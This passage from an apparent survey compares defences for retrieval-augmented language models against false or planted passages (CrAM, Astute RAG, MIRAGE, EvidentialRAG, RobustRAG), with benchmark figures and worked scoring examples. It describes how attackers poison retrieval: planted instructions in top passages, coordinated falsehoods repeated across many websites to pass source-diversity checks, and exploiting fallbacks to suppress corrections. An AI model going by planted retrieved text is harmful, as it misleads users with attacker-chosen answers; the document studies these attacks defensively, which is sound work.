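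In the main experiment, the researchers set the credibility scores by hand. They gave every Wikipedia passage a 10 and every false passage a 1, which they could do because they had GPT-3.5 write the false ones. With four Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B answered 33.1% of the questions correctly. Adding one false passage cut this to 16.0%, and CrAM raised it to 36.9%. CrAM's result is higher than the result without the false passage, probably because some false passages mentioned the right answer while denying it, as in a claim that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein, not Röntgen.

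In a more realistic version, GPT-3.5 rated the passages and accuracy was 30.7%, still better than the 26.6% from discarding passages with low scores. But GPT-3.5 had also written the false passages, so the test doesn't show how well it would rate falsehoods from elsewhere.

CrAM therefore needs credibility scores that an operator has to get from another source. A language model that rates a text can draw only on its own knowledge and the text's style. Ratings of news outlets, like those in the CONFACT experiments, don't cover comments that strangers add to a page.

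The rescaling can also make the chosen heads ignore a passage that the rater considered nearly as credible as the others. If three passages score 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, the third is rescaled to zero. Like RevPRAG, the detector based on activations, CrAM needs access to the model's internals.

### Setting the passages against the model's memory

Astute RAG, by Wang and colleagues, needs no special access to the model. The model first writes a passage from its own memory, or declines if it has nothing reliable to add. It then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups whose members agree, proposes an answer from each group, and picks the answer it considers most reliable. Wang and colleagues prompt it to consider where each passage came from, how many passages support an answer, and whether different sources confirm it.

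One question was who plays Dave in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's answer from memory was Zachary Levi, but four retrieved passages listed Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and correctly chose Lee as its final answer.

For 19.2% of the questions with Google results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly either with retrieval or without it, but not both. The answer without retrieval was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%, so always trusting the same one would be right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of them. Its overall accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% for no retrieval, and it used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval.

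These models are from 2024, and the errors in the passages were mostly accidental. Astute RAG has no certificate, and it puts all the passages into one prompt, so a planted instruction can interfere with the comparison. When Shen and colleagues put such an instruction in the top passage, Astute RAG's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 62.2% to 9.0% with Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 59% to 58% with GPT-4o-mini. The method evidently depends on a capable model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

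### Comparing claims and discarding retrieval

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare single sentences instead of whole passages. Their system treats each sentence as a claim and uses a small model to check whether claims from different passages support or contradict one another. The result is a graph of claims with links of support and contradiction. Each claim gets a score:

score = log(1 + n) + α × trust in the website + β × search score

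Here n is the number of claims that support it, and α and β are fixed weights. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the leading claims. It removes claims that fit badly with the rest, then checks that the share of remaining links that are contradictions is low enough and that the remaining claims come from enough different websites. If both checks pass, the reader answers from those claims. Otherwise, MIRAGE discards everything it retrieved and the reader answers from memory.

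To test this, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make small changes to genuine passages, such as a wrong year or an invented committee. They gave readers 20 passages per question, with none, half or all of them altered. The table averages their results for GPT-4o-mini on four sets of questions with long answers. The score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number of supported claims.

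| Method | Half the passages false | All the passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Retrieval without a defence | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

RobustRAG did worse than no defence, but its certificate does not cover cases where as many as half the passages are bad, and the keyword method is poor at long answers. With another reader, Qwen3 8B, it did somewhat better than no defence.

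With clean passages, MIRAGE scored 87.6 and ordinary retrieval 85.3. When every passage was false, MIRAGE discarded the retrieved text for every question in the main configuration, so its score of 78.0 comes essentially from the model's memory. This worked well because the model knew these subjects well, but memory would help little with last week's news or a small company's refund policy. An attacker could also use the fallback to keep a recent correction out of the answer, since planting enough contradictions might make the model rely on its outdated memory.

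### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

A system can also tell the user that its sources disagree. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to estimate how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. It then converts each passage's estimates into shares that add up to 1, with one share for each answer and one for "undecided". For an irrelevant passage, the "undecided" share is close to 1.

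The system then combines the passages two at a time. The conflict between two passages, K, is the sum of the products of their shares for different answers. Part of it becomes uncertainty:

new undecided share = (product of the two undecided shares) + 0.6 × K

Below 0.35, the system answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it describes the disagreement, and above that it declines to answer.

Suppose one passage gives a weight of 0.8 to answer A and 0.2 to "undecided", and another gives 0.8 to answer B and 0.2 to "undecided". The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both passages are undecided with weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The undecided share is therefore 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42, and the system reports that the sources disagree. If both passages supported A, the undecided share would be only 0.04.

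EvidentialRAG was tested on questions from the CRAG benchmark for which the retrieved text is ambiguous or contradictory. Its answers contained unsupported or contradicted statements 34.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for ordinary retrieval and 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks whether the retrieved text is good enough. When there was a conflict, EvidentialRAG described it properly in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. It also declined to answer more often, 39.2% of the time instead of 25.1%.

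This caution did little harm to performance on ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, EvidentialRAG scored within a point of Corrective RAG and declined to answer only 5.2% of the time. It took 1.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

Hossain and colleagues did not test text planted by an attacker. An attacker would find it harder to make such a system state a chosen falsehood, but might easily stop it from stating the truth. In the example above, one confident false passage is enough to make the system report disagreement instead of answering directly.

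### When false claims agree

All of these methods except CrAM treat agreement between passages as evidence. Eletter and colleagues justify this on the grounds that correct claims tend to recur across sources, whereas false ones tend to contradict each other. This is plausible when mistakes are independent. If each of ten passages independently has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer, six or more will give it only 0.6% of the time. But if all ten copy a single source that has a 20% chance of being wrong, they will all be wrong 20% of the time.

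MIRAGE's test was designed so that the assumption held. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the false claims were unlikely to agree with each other. PoisonedRAG's planted texts, by contrast, all support the same false answer. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may rate coordinated falsehoods as trustworthy when they are repeated across sources.

Much of MIRAGE's protection depends on its check on the number of websites. When the researchers removed that check, MIRAGE's score with entirely false passages fell from 78.0 to 57.3. But the Pravda network and the scammers who plant telephone numbers already publish on many different websites, so either could supply enough matching claims to pass the check.

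EvidentialRAG can also count a copy as independent support, because it is designed to treat differently worded versions of an answer as the same answer. Suppose a second passage for B follows the two in the example above. By the paper's formula, the undecided share drops from 0.42 to 0.22, and the system answers B without mentioning the disagreement, even if the new passage is only a reworded copy of the first B passage. The order of the passages also matters. If both B passages come first and the A passage last, the undecided share is 0.47, and the system still reports a conflict.

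RobustRAG's certificate is valid wherever the bad passages come from, because it assumes only that there are few of them. Mass-produced text makes that assumption less likely to hold. In the voting example, the certificate covers two bad passages, so it no longer applies if someone gets three false pages into the top ten.

Coordinated passages do less harm when they are a minority. ReliabilityRAG still performed reasonably well on Natural Questions when up to 40% of 50 passages were bad. That test favoured the defence, because the researchers had removed irrelevant documents and placed the bad ones at the lowest ranks. CrAM held up fairly well when three false passages supported the same wrong answer alongside four genuine ones. Its scores don't depend on how many passages agree, so if the scores are right, false passages can't mislead it just by agreeing with each other.

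Astute RAG and MIRAGE benefit from checking passages against the model's memory, which is partly independent of them. However, models also learn from the web, so a false claim that was widespread before training may appear in both.

The other half of the assumption, that true claims are repeated, can fail without an attacker. When a museum changes its opening hours, its own page may be the only correct one for weeks, while ten travel sites still give the old times. A vote would pick the outdated answer and might certify it.

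One remedy is to count each original source once. Suppose the seven A passages in the voting example all derive from three news reports. A then leads by only 3 to 1, and replacing one true report with a false one would make a tie, so the certificate would cover no bad sources. This remedy requires the system to know which pages copied which. Matching text reveals close copies, but an attacker can use a language model to reword a claim any number of times, and two honest reporters who describe the same event may also use similar words.
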